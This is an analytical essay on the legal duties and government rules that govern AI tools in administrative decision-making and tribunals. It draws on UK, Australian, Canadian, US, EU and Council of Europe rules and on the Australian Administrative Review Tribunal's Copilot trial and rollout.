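Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The articles cover significant decisions, which are those with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person. Stopping a benefit would normally qualify.

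If such a decision uses personal data and is solely automated, Article 22C entitles the person to get information about the decision, make representations, have a human intervene, and contest the result. Article 22B lets organisations use especially sensitive data, such as health records, in solely automated decisions only under narrow conditions. Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, make regulations about which cases count as having meaningful human involvement.

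The Act does not specify how much human involvement is meaningful. According to *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the person must be able to exercise real influence before the decision takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to change it. An official who approves 200 recommended debts in an hour without opening the files would presumably not meet this standard. The Act sets a looser standard for the intelligence services, whose decisions do not count as "entirely automated" if a human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them.

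The human involvement must also happen while the decision is being made. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* distinguishes this involvement from human intervention, which is a review afterwards. A department's automated refusal is therefore still an automated decision even if the claimant can appeal to a tribunal.

The details remain unsettled. The ICO (2026) consulted on draft guidance between 31 March and 29 May 2026, but its successor, the Information Commission, still called the guidance "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (November 2026). The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft, reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* quotes the regulator as saying that the new law moves "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with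 safeguards".

This right applies only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Suppose a British benefits official receives an AI recommendation to recover £1,500, reads the file for ten minutes and agrees. Her involvement is probably meaningful, so none of the safeguards in Article 22C applies, even if she would have reached a different figure without the recommendation.

### Tameside and the gap between advice and decision

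In *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, the legal writer Samiul Huq (2026) argues that where AI materially influences a decision, the duty to inquire should cover the tool as well as the facts of the case. Officials would need a sufficient basis for thinking the tool suitable and reliable. How much they had to find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily they relied on the tool.

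In *Tameside*, a local council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After an election, the new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils before the school year began. Teachers threatened not to cooperate, and the education secretary, who thought there was too little time to select them, ordered the council to return to the original scheme.

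According to Lord Diplock, one of the judges, the minister had to ask the correct question and take reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The correct question was whether the difficulties made it unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister knew about the teachers' threat, but he had not found out whether the council could select pupils reasonably well without the teachers.

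Huq treats an AI recommendation a bit like the teachers' threat, as something an official may consider but must understand before relying on it. Suppose the developers of a tool that estimates benefit debts tested it only on people with steady wages. An official who used it for casual workers without knowing this would be missing the most important fact about it. Robodebt's averaging had a similar flaw.

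Courts have made such challenges hard to win, however. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that it is mainly up to the authority to decide what to look into. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had the information it needed, even if more inquiries would have been sensible. This is a version of the *Wednesbury* standard in English law. The missing information must be so central that deciding without it was irrational. In a 2019 immigration case, the Court of Appeal added that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information.

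Huq reports that Paul Craig, who wrote a leading textbook on administrative law, wants a more demanding duty than this standard imposes where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Craig also suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate because, if an authority relies substantially on a tool's recommendation, the tool's reliability may become central to the decision, and it would then be irrational not to investigate it.

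The duty may already vary with context. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a recent case suggesting that it is more demanding in some decisions to detain migrants. Huq's approach would be easier for a court to adopt, because it needs no new legal test, but it seems to work best against authorities that did almost nothing. An authority that ran one small, badly designed trial could say that it had inquired, and a court that asks only whether this was rational might accept it. Craig's approach would let the court examine the quality of the trial.

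Huq writes about officials and public authorities, so applying the argument to tribunals takes a further step. A tribunal hears evidence from both sides and can question them about it. A member can ask the café worker about her payslips but can't cross-examine a summariser. No individual member could realistically test a summariser either, so the tribunal would have to test it and give members the results. This is still a scholar's argument based on English law, and an Australian court would need its own authority for such a duty.

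### When there is no invented citation

The ARIHQ claimants could prove their case because the arbitrator had been careless. Suppose a tribunal member asks an AI tool to decide the café worker's case and write the reasons, then spends an afternoon checking them. Every cited case exists and every date matches the payslips, so the member signs. The member has checked the reasons for accuracy but has not independently assessed the outcome. This is still inappropriate reliance, and it may also be unlawful delegation, but nothing in the decision would make the applicant suspicious. Automation bias can produce the same result even when the member does not intend to hand over the decision.

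The style of a decision is weak evidence that officials used AI. Elsbury, a tax adviser, suspected that HMRC had used it to reject claims for research tax credits, because HMRC's letters were so uniform. In December 2023 he asked HMRC under freedom of information law. HMRC refused to confirm or deny it, and the regulator backed the refusal. In 2025 a tribunal ordered HMRC to disclose whether it had used AI and, if so, when, according to Tax Journal's *Tribunal orders HMRC to disclose whether it used AI in R&D claims*. Even a full answer would not show how much officials relied on AI. In Australia's tribunal, uniform wording is even weaker evidence of AI use, because members may use authorised standard paragraphs.

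The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them. A duty to disclose would help, but a statement such as "I used AI to summarise the file" reveals little about who weighed the evidence. Sheehan treated the secrecy of deliberations as a reason to forbid delegation, but that secrecy can also stop a party from asking how a decision-maker wrote the reasons.

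Records from the tool could sometimes supply the missing evidence of how the member reached the decision. If they showed that the member requested a full draft four minutes after opening the bundle, a court might infer that she had not yet formed a view. But records of ten careful questions over two days would be ambiguous, because the member could have been testing her own reasoning or gradually adopting the tool's.

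A failure to inquire would be easier to prove if the courts accepted Huq's argument and extended it to tribunals. The café worker could ask what the tribunal knew about the tool's mistakes before it let members use it, and the answer should be in the tribunal's files. She would not have to show what the member was thinking.

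## Rules that require assessment and testing before an AI tool is used

If the café worker asks what the tribunal knew about a tool's mistakes, the tribunal can answer from its files only if someone checked for mistakes beforehand. Several governments now require public bodies to check before they use AI. The rules differ in detail, but staff typically describe the intended use, classify it by risk, assess whom it could harm, test the tool and name an owner. Someone in authority then approves, limits or refuses the use.

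How much assessment and testing rules protect an applicant depends on whether they bind the tribunal, cover tools that only help the tribunal member, and apply during a trial.

### From proposal to approval

Under version 2.0 of Australia's policy for the responsible use of AI in government, the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) asks agencies to assess each "use case", meaning a specific application of AI. According to the DTA's *Appendix A*, an agency may assess the many use cases of a product like Copilot one by one, or treat the whole product as a single use and take the precautions needed for its riskiest function. The first option avoids a lot of paperwork for harmless uses, but it relies on people keeping to the approved ones, and someone with permission to use Copilot for emails can also paste in a hearing bundle.

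The agency must decide whether the policy covers a use of AI while it is still designing that use. The policy applies if the use meets any one of five conditions. Two of them will often apply in a tribunal: the AI will "materially influence administrative decisions" that affect people, or its design involves personal data. The policy excludes incidental uses, such as grammar checks in off-the-shelf software. The Administrative Review Tribunal's own code is much stricter and forbids AI proofreading.

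The agency must start an impact assessment at the design stage of any use that the policy covers. The DTA's *AI use case impact assessment* requires the agency to finish the assessment and put the agreed precautions in place before deployment. If the rating is high, the agency must report the use to its accountable official, a senior person responsible for AI, and put a board or senior executive in charge of it. If the agency then goes ahead, it must also tell the DTA and review the use at least every twelve months. If the rating is medium, the agency only has to consider extra oversight.

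Every covered use also needs an entry in an internal register, with an accountable owner who is usually not the tribunal member deciding the case. The owner can explain why the tribunal approved a summariser, while the member has to explain why the café worker lost. If the summary omits a payslip and the member misses it, the owner can say that members were told to read the file, and the member can say that the tribunal had approved the tool. The member is still legally responsible for the decision, but the café worker may need answers from both.

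Canadian federal departments score AI systems with the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 75. The share of risk points a system receives determines which of four levels it falls under, from little or no impact to very high impact. A department that earns at least 80% of the precaution points deducts 15% from the system's risk score.

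A system with 90 risk points, or 53%, would be on Level III, but 60 points for precautions would lower its risk score to 76.5, or 45%, and move it to Level II. The level determines the safeguards. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required a human to make the final decision only at Levels III and IV. The department's deputy head had to approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, had to approve a Level IV system. At Level II and above, at least one qualified expert had to review the system, and the department had to publish the review or a summary.

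Under another of the questionnaire's rules, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This is sensibly cautious for questions about precautions, but for questions about risk it means that a department can get a lower score by knowing less about its system.

The Canadian government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The aims included better testing and monitoring and more accountability for senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The draft amendments, in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the rule that a human must make the final decision at the top two levels. They proposed requiring departments to test for accuracy before launch, whereas the 2023 version had named only bias and other causes of unfair outcomes.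 They also proposed that departments record each time a person overrides the system. Such records would help a tribunal identify members who never override a tool and so may not be checking it.

Neither country's process gives much guidance on when to refuse a tool. A high rating brings more oversight and requires approval from more senior officials, but a determined agency can usually continue. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's proposed ban on AI for judicial decision-making would rule out some tools earlier, since it covers tools that predict or evaluate. A tribunal that followed it could reject a tool for ranking witnesses by credibility without testing its accuracy.

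A tribunal may also have reason to refuse an AI tool if a simpler solution would work. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) adopted its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) in December 2025. CEPEJ is part of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Under the guidelines, a court should start with a problem and use generative AI only if other solutions are ineffective or inefficient. If tribunal members mainly struggle to find documents in a bundle, better file names and an ordinary search function might be enough.

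### Which tribunals the rules bind

According to the DTA's *Implementation* (2025), the Australian policy binds all non-corporate Commonwealth entities, roughly the federal bodies that are legally part of the Commonwealth. The Administrative Review Tribunal reports its compliance with the policy. The policy does not cover state tribunals.

Canada's directive binds about 97 federal institutions, which are listed in three schedules to the Financial Administration Act. The official guide to the directive's scope doesn't mention tribunals, so each tribunal has to check whether it is listed.

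The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, applies to agencies in the executive branch. It therefore covers immigration judges, who work for the Department of Justice, but not the federal courts. The EU's AI Act has rules for AI that assists "judicial authorities" in member states. It doesn't define the term, so it is somewhat unclear whether the rules cover independent review bodies outside the court system.

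None of these four regimes binds the UK's tribunals. The UK does belong to the Council of Europe, but CEPEJ's guidelines are only advice.

Rules that bind a tribunal raise a question about its independence, because the government that writes them is also a party to the tribunal's cases. Reporting a tool to the DTA seems harmless, since it reveals nothing about how a member will decide. Canada's approval system would be more troubling if a tribunal had a Level IV tool, because ministers would then decide whether members could use software that influences appeals against ministers' departments. A tribunal could avoid this by having its president approve tools under the same standards, but then nobody outside the tribunal would check the approval.

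To protect individual judges from pressure, CEPEJ also recommends that they have a right to opt out of AI suggestions and never have to justify departing from one. A tribunal can therefore approve a tool, but it shouldn't make members use it or ask them to explain why they disagree with it.

### Tools that only assist a person

Most tools that tribunals are considering don't decide anything. A rule that applied only to automated decisions would miss them.

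According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies when a system shows an officer an assessment, recommendation, score or summary during the decision-making process, even if the officer makes the final decision. The guide's examples include summarising client information so that officers can determine eligibility. The directive does not cover summarising an unclassified news article for colleagues or checking that every mandatory field on a form is filled in.

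The EU's AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if its purpose is to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. People who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard its output. But the Act exempts tools that pose no significant risk because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A developer could call a tool that summarises case bundles preparatory, since the judge reads the summary before deciding. A critic could reply that choosing which facts to include is part of interpreting them.

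The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems from mid-2026 to December 2027, according to CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026). High-risk systems will then need an assessment of their impact on fundamental rights, among other things.

The American memorandum has a narrower test. Its main safeguards, including testing before deployment and an impact assessment, apply when an AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not a human oversees the decision. An AI summary would rarely be a principal basis if the judge read the whole file.

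This is a problem for both the American test and Australia's "materially influence" test. A summary's influence on decisions depends on how members use it, which the tribunal can't know before trialling the tool. If the tribunal expects every member to read every page, it will conclude that the summary has little influence and needs few safeguards. If members then skim the file, the classification will be wrong and the tool will already be in use. Canada avoids the problem because its test depends only on whether the officer sees the output. In Australia, the separate condition about personal data will usually bring a summariser under the policy anyway.

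Canada's rules also cover a broader range of systems, including software with fixed rules as well as AI, provided that it replaces or assists judgement. They exclude plain calculations and straightforward criteria set by law, such as a minimum age. Robodebt's averaging was a calculation, but officials, not the law, had set the method, so there is a good argument that Canada's directive would have covered it. Australia's AI policy might not have covered it, because the policy defines AI as a system that "infers" how to generate its outputs, and Robodebt applied a formula. The DTA lists separate guidance for automated decision-making.

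### When a trial counts as use

Suppose a tribunal runs a three-month trial of an AI summariser on 200 live benefit appeals. If the tool leaves out a decisive document in 2% of cases and the tribunal members don't notice, four people may get a wrong decision that is as binding as any other. If the rules exempt trials, the tribunal could complete its impact assessment after the trial, too late to prevent those errors.

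There are decent reasons for some kind of exemption. Agencies can't assess a tool well without trying it, and if every small experiment needs months of paperwork, they may skip experiments and buy a finished product based on the vendor's claims. But these reasons only support exempting tests that can't affect anyone. A tribunal can learn a lot by running a summariser on closed cases, where it has already issued the decision.

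Under Canada's directive, a pilot counts as production, and is therefore covered, if its outputs contribute to decisions that affect even some real clients. The guide explicitly includes beta testing, in which a limited group tries an unfinished product. The directive does not cover tests on sample data or experiments whose results play no part in real decisions, although the rules on privacy and security still apply.

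Australia's policy exempts "early-stage experimentation" on three conditions. The experiment must not commit the agency to going ahead or to design decisions that would affect later use, it must not risk harming anyone, and it must not create or worsen any privacy or security risk. A trial on live appeals would probably fail the second condition, and the third as well if the tool handled real files. But the agency decides whether its experiment qualifies. If the agency is likely to go ahead with the use, the policy advises applying the safeguards during the experiment but doesn't strictly require it.

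Australian agencies have until 15 December 2026 to begin assessing new uses of AI and until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing ones, so an agency could run a trial in 2026 before its assessment process was ready. In June 2026, the Administrative Review Tribunal disclosed a staff trial of Copilot while its process for assessing uses was still in development, according to the APS AI Tracker's *Administrative Review Tribunal*, a page that follows changes in the tribunal's public AI statement.

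The American memorandum has the broadest exemption. An agency may run a pilot without the main safeguards if the pilot is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies and tracks it. The agency should give people notice and let them opt in where possible, and apply the safeguards where practicable. A small pilot harms fewer people than a rollout, but its size doesn't protect the applicants whose appeals are in it.

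The EU has a separate procedure for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions before they go on the market. The provider needs an approved plan and the informed consent of the people taking part. A test may last six months and be extended once for up to another six. It must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. Tribunals would find the requirements on consent and reversibility difficult to meet. The café worker might consent because she fears that refusing will delay her appeal. And once a member has issued a decision, the tribunal generally can't take it back because a summary was faulty.

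| Rules | Tribunals they bind | Tools that only assist | Trials on live cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian policy, version 2.0 | Federal tribunals that are non-corporate Commonwealth entities | Covered if they materially influence decisions or use personal data | Usually covered, but the agency judges whether the exemption applies |
| Canadian directive | Those in the listed schedules | Covered, including summaries | Covered |
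| US memorandum M-25-21 | Those in the executive branch | Main safeguards apply if the output is a principal basis for the decision | Agencies may exempt limited pilots |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules from December 2027 | Judicial authorities in EU states | Covered, except for some procedural and preparatory tasks | Allowed under special conditions |
| CEPEJ guidelines | None, as they are advice | Covered, with more safeguards for riskier tasks | Recommended before wider use |

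### The Council of Europe's phases

CEPEJ recommends introducing generative AI in phases, so that a court has experience with simple tasks before it tries harder ones. In a preparatory phase, the court checks whether it is ready, trains staff, writes safety protocols and sets up an oversight committee.

The first phase covers administrative tasks, such as extracting names, dates and amounts from documents and putting them into templates. The court measures the effect on workload, how satisfied users are and how long they take to adapt. In the second phase, it may also use the tool to produce indexes and chronologies for long files, help with routine orders and list disputed issues. It should then compare work done with and without the tool and look for bias in decisions.

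Courts may not use AI to summarise procedural documents until the third phase. To enter that phase, a court needs a positive evaluation of the earlier phases, specific approval for each step, and a clear plan for returning to the old system. AI drafting of decisions comes last, and only in highly standardised procedures. A judge must still make every decision and approve every output.

CEPEJ's order is generally sensible, but one placement is doubtful. It allows lists of disputed issues before summaries, yet a judge who reads the file is more likely to notice that a summary omits a payslip than that the wording of an issue shifts the burden of proof.

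CEPEJ also suggests limiting pilots to payment orders, small claims, standardised fines and similar disputes where all the evidence is in documents. The café worker's case falls outside this group if the member has to decide whether to believe her, even though her debt looks like a simple claim for a fixed sum. The tax dispute in *VP Evans* fits better in this respect, although the sum is much larger.

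Many courts have not waited for the third phase. In an October 2025 CEPEJ survey, 46% of the 33 states that replied confirmed that their courts used generative AI, with summarising documents among the most common uses. The evaluations that should come before such use are scarce. CEPEJ's second report lists 176 digital and AI tools for justice systems but finds that countries have no systematic way to collect and analyse data on the effects of AI.

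Some of the guidelines would be very hard to follow. One would limit courts to interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making. Current language models can explain an answer, but the explanation may not match the process that produced it. Read literally, this rule would exclude Copilot and nearly every other tool that courts are trying, even for tasks that the same guidelines recommend.

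Being able to stop using the tool is the most useful part of the plan, but dropping a faulty summariser protects only future applicants. It doesn't help people whose cases judges have already decided with the tool, unless the court has a list of those cases and some way to reopen them. A tribunal would therefore do well to record every case in a trial from the first day, and find out beforehand which remedies would still be available if the tool turned out to be faulty.

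### A bundle summariser in Australia and Canada

The rules differ considerably in what they would require for the ten-member trial of a summariser. In Australia, the tribunal would first have to lift its code's ban on entering case data into generative AI. The policy would then cover the summariser because benefit files contain a lot of personal data. The tribunal would name an owner, enter the use in its register and begin an impact assessment.

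The policy requires the tribunal to finish this assessment before it deploys the tool, but does not specify whether a trial on live cases is deployment. The DTA's *Appendix 1*, a checklist for agencies adopting AI, suggests that the assessment should come before such a trial. It includes a check that the agency has done an impact assessment before even a proof of concept, and it treats a pilot, with real-world testing, as a later stage. The tribunal might argue that it deploys the tool only at rollout, and the checklist has less force than a duty, but it is safer to read the policy as requiring the assessment before the trial.

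The requirements would then depend largely on the risk rating. Agencies must consider risk carefully when they use AI in the administration of justice, but such uses are not automatically high-risk. If the tribunal rated the summariser high-risk, it would have to put a board or senior executive in charge of it and soon report it to the DTA. These steps would be optional if the tribunal rated it medium-risk on the assumption that members would still read the files, even though the trial was supposed to test that assumption.

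If Canada's directive bound the tribunal, it would apply more clearly to this trial, because the guide covers summaries for decision-makers and using the tool on 200 live appeals counts as production. The tribunal would have to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the first live case, and publish the final results. If the summariser reached Level II, an outside expert would probably have to review it too, since the 2023 version and the draft amendments both required this. The tribunal could avoid the directive during the trial by using only closed cases, which would also protect applicants.

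An applicant would be better off under the Canadian rules, mainly because she could read the assessment before her hearing and ask about its weak points. The Australian register is internal, and the policy's requirements for individual uses don't include publishing the assessment. But Australia usefully requires agencies to update an assessment when a use changes materially, and the DTA advises them to watch for changes the vendor makes. A summariser can suddenly get worse because the vendor has replaced the model behind it, even if the tribunal has changed nothing.

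Neither process sets a maximum error rate. A tribunal could complete the paperwork for a summariser that omits a decisive document in one case out of 50, as long as it recorded the risk and listed a precaution. The obvious precaution is that members will read the whole file and catch the omission, and both processes let the tribunal list this without first showing that members do it.

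## How Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal trials AI before rollout

In the trials it has disclosed, the Administrative Review Tribunal gives AI tools to its staff, mostly for office work. These trials are more modest than a bundle summariser for members. Kyrou described them on 25 June 2026 at a seminar of Canada's National Judicial Institute in Edmonton. He said the tribunal was "trialling, testing and assessing potential uses of AI before any broader rollout", because it particularly wanted to avoid inappropriate reliance on AI and to keep accountability and judgement with humans. Less than six months later, staff had Copilot licences and members had limited access to a chat version of it.

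### What counts as inappropriate reliance

Kyrou made this remark in the part of his speech about administration, by which he means services such as IT, finance, records and security. The public sees little of this work, and he accepts AI there if the tribunal controls it properly. He opposes AI in decision-making altogether. A successful staff trial is therefore not meant to lead to AI in members' reasoning.

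He does not define inappropriate reliance, and his speech supports two readings. He worries that AI output can be inaccurate or invented, and calls decisions based on flawed output "sloppy work". On this reading, reliance is inappropriate only when nobody has checked the output. He also argues that judges and members have to weigh competing considerations and make value judgements that no formula can capture, and that AI lacks the values to do this. On that reading, a member who adopts a tool's view of a case relies on it inappropriately even if she has checked every fact.

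Kyrou also repeats a question from Robert French, the former Chief Justice, about whether using a tool to resolve a dispute is any different from throwing dice if nobody can tell how the tool reached its answer. The comparison is a little unfair, because a dice throw doesn't depend on the evidence and one can measure how often a tool is right. But neither would give the café worker a reason she could challenge.

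The Administrative Review Tribunal came closer to a definition in August 2026, when its practice direction said it expects parties to check AI output independently before relying on it. The tribunal could easily apply the same test to its staff. For example, it could count how many people send out Copilot's meeting notes without reading them. Without a test like this, a trial probably could not show whether staff relied on AI too much.

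Kyrou does not knowingly use AI at work or in private. He says he doesn't understand it well enough to feel comfortable with it, and he avoids some financial products for the same reason. He also wants his decisions to keep the voice and style he has developed over many years. His choice probably has little effect on which office tools the tribunal adopts, since approvals go through its administrative side.

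### The tribunal's statements since 2025

Australian federal agencies must publish an AI transparency statement, a web page describing the AI they use and how they govern it. The tribunal has changed its statement several times. The table lists the main changes, most of them taken from the APS AI Tracker, which uses an AI model to write its summaries.

| Version | What the tribunal disclosed or changed |
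|---|---|
| February 2025 | Listed AI tools only on its website, and planned mandatory training for members and staff |
| December 2025 | Moved responsibility for AI from the chief information officer to the chief operating officer |
| February 2026 | Moved it back, and made training mandatory for staff, contractors and consultants |
| April 2026 | Named a chief AI officer to share responsibility for approvals |
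| June 2026 | Disclosed the Copilot trial and other pilots, and stated a ban on public AI |
| December 2026 | Reported Copilot licences for staff and limited chat access for members, and removed the stated ban |

In February 2025 the Administrative Review Tribunal listed two AI services, both for visitors to its website. ReadSpeaker reads pages aloud, and Google Translate puts them into other languages. The tribunal does not guarantee that either is accurate, so if the café worker uses Google Translate to read the tribunal's instructions in Vietnamese, she bears the risk of a mistranslation.

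The tribunal also stated that it did not use AI in its review decision-making and did not intend to. It ruled out AI for "operational decisions" too, but did not define the term. Deciding which appeals are urgent would presumably count. Drafting the letter that asks the café worker for missing payslips probably would not, but if the letter asks for the wrong months, the member may still end up with the wrong evidence.

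The tribunal's internal AI policy covers members as well as staff. Before anyone uses an AI service, the tribunal must evaluate it against set criteria, with both a business and a technology review, and approve it. Users must then check its output. In a 2026 freedom of information case, the tribunal found that staff had reasonably searched for documents without AI, since its policy did not approve the use of AI. The law firm Sparke Helmore summarises the case in *Kline and the Registrar Administrative Review Tribunal (Freedom of information)*.

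The Administrative Review Tribunal disclosed the Copilot trial in its statement of 18 June 2026, a week before Kyrou's speech. It described a coordinated trial of premium Copilot features for staff, and pilots of other Microsoft products for back-office work. Kyrou gave more detail about the four tools:

- Premium Copilot includes AI agents named Researcher and Analyst, which can draw on tribunal information across all Microsoft products.
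- Teams Facilitator writes notes during meetings and keeps track of the agenda and of who has agreed to do what.
- Security Copilot helps to detect and analyse cyber threats.
- GitHub Copilot for Azure helps technical staff to write code and configure systems.

The assistant that searches across Microsoft products probably carries the most risk for applicants, because it could find a medical report that someone saved in the wrong folder years ago. A meeting note-taker has access only to the meeting it records. The tribunal said that any AI with access to its data stayed within its controlled technical environment. This protects applicants from outsiders, but it doesn't prevent the assistant from showing a document to staff who shouldn't see it.

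The tribunal is also stricter about AI note-takers in hearings than in staff meetings. Under another of its practice directions, nobody may record a hearing with an AI agent unless the member or registrar in charge expressly permits it.

### Who approves a tool

In June 2026, every use of an AI service had to go through an approval process. The chief information officer and the chief data and AI officer shared responsibility for approvals, working with the Senior Management Committee and the chief executive.

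The chief information officer is also the accountable official under the government's AI policy. This role passed to the chief operating officer and back in less than three months. The changes may have had ordinary staffing reasons, but they make it harder to identify who should answer for a tool. If a pilot approved in January 2026 went wrong in March, the official who could explain the approval would no longer be in charge.

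The president has no stated role in these approvals. According to the Administrative Review Tribunal's *Corporate Plan 2026–27* (2026), the Senior Management Committee helps the chief executive run the administration. Kyrou sits on a different body, the Tribunal Advisory Committee, with the chief executive and the heads of the tribunal's case areas. This committee oversees the caseload and members' professional development, and encourages discussion between those who decide cases and those who run the administration.

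This division works well for security software, which doesn't affect how members decide appeals. It is less suitable for a tool that members will use. Technology officials can judge whether Copilot keeps data safe, but they are less likely to notice if its summary of a legal test puts the burden of proof on the wrong party. The Tribunal Advisory Committee would be an obvious place to consider this, and the tribunal may already discuss AI there.

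### What the trial was meant to find out

The tribunal gave three aims for the Copilot trial in June: staff would build capability, better understand risks and controls, and identify potential uses. These are sensible aims for people new to a tool, but a trial with such aims can hardly fail, because staff who spend a few months with Copilot will nearly always learn something and think of a use for it.

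To decide on rollout, the tribunal needs to ask questions that could have discouraging answers, such as whether staff still save time after correcting the tool's mistakes, or whether Researcher ever shows people files they shouldn't see. It may have asked such questions internally, but its June statement, its corporate plan and Kyrou's speech don't reveal how many staff took part, how long the trial lasted, what the tribunal measured, what result would have made it stop or what the results were. The move to licences suggests that someone considered the trial a success, but the reasons aren't public.

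The tribunal discloses much more about its new case management system. The corporate plan gives the budget (A$29.64 million) and the first groups of cases on the system, which include appeals about disability support. The Digital Transformation Agency and the Department of Finance oversee the project. The system is a far larger investment than a few software licences, which partly justifies the difference in disclosure, but a tool's cost is a poor guide to how much it could affect decisions.

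In the same plan, published in August 2026, the tribunal said it still had to develop an AI strategy and roadmap. In June it had reported having a "strategic position" on adopting AI, as the government's policy requires. These may be different documents, with the position setting out general aims and the roadmap setting out steps. If so, the tribunal ran its trial before it had a published plan for what should follow.

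### Why ordinary performance figures won't reveal mistakes

The corporate plan has five performance measures, none of which concerns AI:

- the number of applications finalised, with a target of 74,942 for the year
- the share of cases finalised within a time limit, such as 90% of social security cases within six months
- the share of decisions set aside by the courts, which should stay below 5%
- the share of decisions that members deliver on time after a hearing, which should be at least 85%
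- users' satisfaction with the review process, which should be at least 70%

The first, second and fourth of these measures would improve if AI helped the tribunal work faster, even if it also led to more factual errors. Satisfaction might improve too, because people like shorter waits and often can't tell that a finding of fact is wrong.

Only the court figure measures mistakes directly, and it covers only errors of law that someone takes to court. It is also slow to change. The tribunal divides the number of appeals that courts allowed in the latest year by its average number of decisions over the previous three years. If it made 60,000 decisions a year and a faulty tool caused courts to set aside another 120, the figure would rise by only 0.2 percentage points, and many of those rulings would come a year or more after the tribunal began using the tool.

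The tribunal has more than 130,000 cases on hand, nearly 21 months of work at this year's target, and the number is rising. Members are also under individual pressure, because their performance standard allows them to be late with no more than 15% of the cases they finalise in a year, apart from delays with an approved reason. A member with overdue decisions and access to a chatbot has a strong incentive to ask it for help.

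### The December 2026 rollout

In December 2026 the tribunal moved Copilot from a trial to general licences for staff, according to the APS AI Tracker. The tribunal also set out its safeguards in more detail. The accountable official and the chief AI officer now approve each use, and the tribunal commits to the impact assessments that the government's policy requires.

Two named officials make accountability clearer than a committee does, because an applicant or auditor knows whom to ask. But the chief AI officer may have conflicting duties. The Federal Court's chief AI officer is responsible for driving the adoption of AI. If the tribunal's chief AI officer has the same task, one of the two people who can refuse a tool is also expected to get staff to use more AI tools.

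After a tool goes live, the tribunal plans to evaluate it, review it according to its risk, and send reports on its usage to the Senior Management Committee. These reports could show that nobody uses a tool, or that a single team uses it all day. They are less useful for detecting inappropriate reliance, because staff who check every answer may use Copilot as often as staff who check none. An evaluation could examine reliance directly by comparing a sample of the tool's output with what staff did with it.

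The tribunal also has a plan for responding to AI incidents and an email address for raising concerns about AI with the accountable official. It has now completed its register of AI uses and assigned owners for each use, both of which were unfinished in June. But it moved the date for completing its wider work on responsible AI from 1 to 15 December, so it began the rollout while still developing some of the processes meant to govern it. The remaining work may only be paperwork, but a trial before rollout is a good opportunity to finish it.

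One new use, listed in the tracker as information retrieval, has been approved and is in development. It may be the quick search of internal policy documents that the tribunal gave in earlier statements as an example of a future use. A tool that searches leave policies would pose little risk to applicants, but connecting it to case files could let it determine which documents a member sees first. The tribunal classifies none of its current uses as having a significant effect on the public.

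The December statement no longer includes the ban on access to public AI or the assurance that all AI with access to tribunal data stays in a controlled environment. The tracker describes this as the tribunal dropping its ban, but the tribunal may have kept the ban in its internal policy. If it did lift the ban, staff could use a public chatbot for harmless tasks, such as finding a spreadsheet formula. They would still have to obey privacy law and keep case information confidential.

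In its August practice direction, the tribunal warns parties that information they enter into a public tool may become available to other people. An applicant whose file contains a psychiatric report would want the same warning to apply to the staff who handle it. Restoring one sentence to the statement would make clear that it does.

### A chat tool for members

Members received limited access to Copilot Chat in December. Their code of conduct forbids them to enter any tribunal information into generative AI, but it still lets them use AI for general research. In June the tribunal prohibited public AI and offered the Copilot trial only to staff, which left members with no obvious tool for that research. Copilot Chat gives them one, and if "limited" means that it can't open members' files and emails, the limit fits the code well.

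A permitted question can quickly turn into a forbidden one. Suppose the member in the café worker's case asks how courts treat a payment for work done in an earlier fortnight, which is general research. If she adds that the applicant received A$800 on 3 May for shifts in April, she has entered case data. If she then asks whether the A$800 counts as income for May, she is also seeking guidance on the outcome. Even if she left out the name and date and called the applicant "someone", the facts would still come from the file.

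The tribunal could reduce this risk by blocking uploads and pasted documents, but software can't easily recognise a case that someone describes in her own words. Inspecting what members type would be more effective, but it would let administrators read a member's thoughts about an undecided case.

The tribunal has already recognised that such material is sensitive. In the freedom of information case described by Sparke Helmore, it refused to release a deputy president's draft decisions and exchanges with an associate (a member's assistant). It reasoned that members must be free to revise their thinking without worrying that others will see it. A member's questions to a chatbot can reveal as much as a draft. The tribunal could log these questions but allow a senior member, rather than a technology official, to read them only after a specific complaint.

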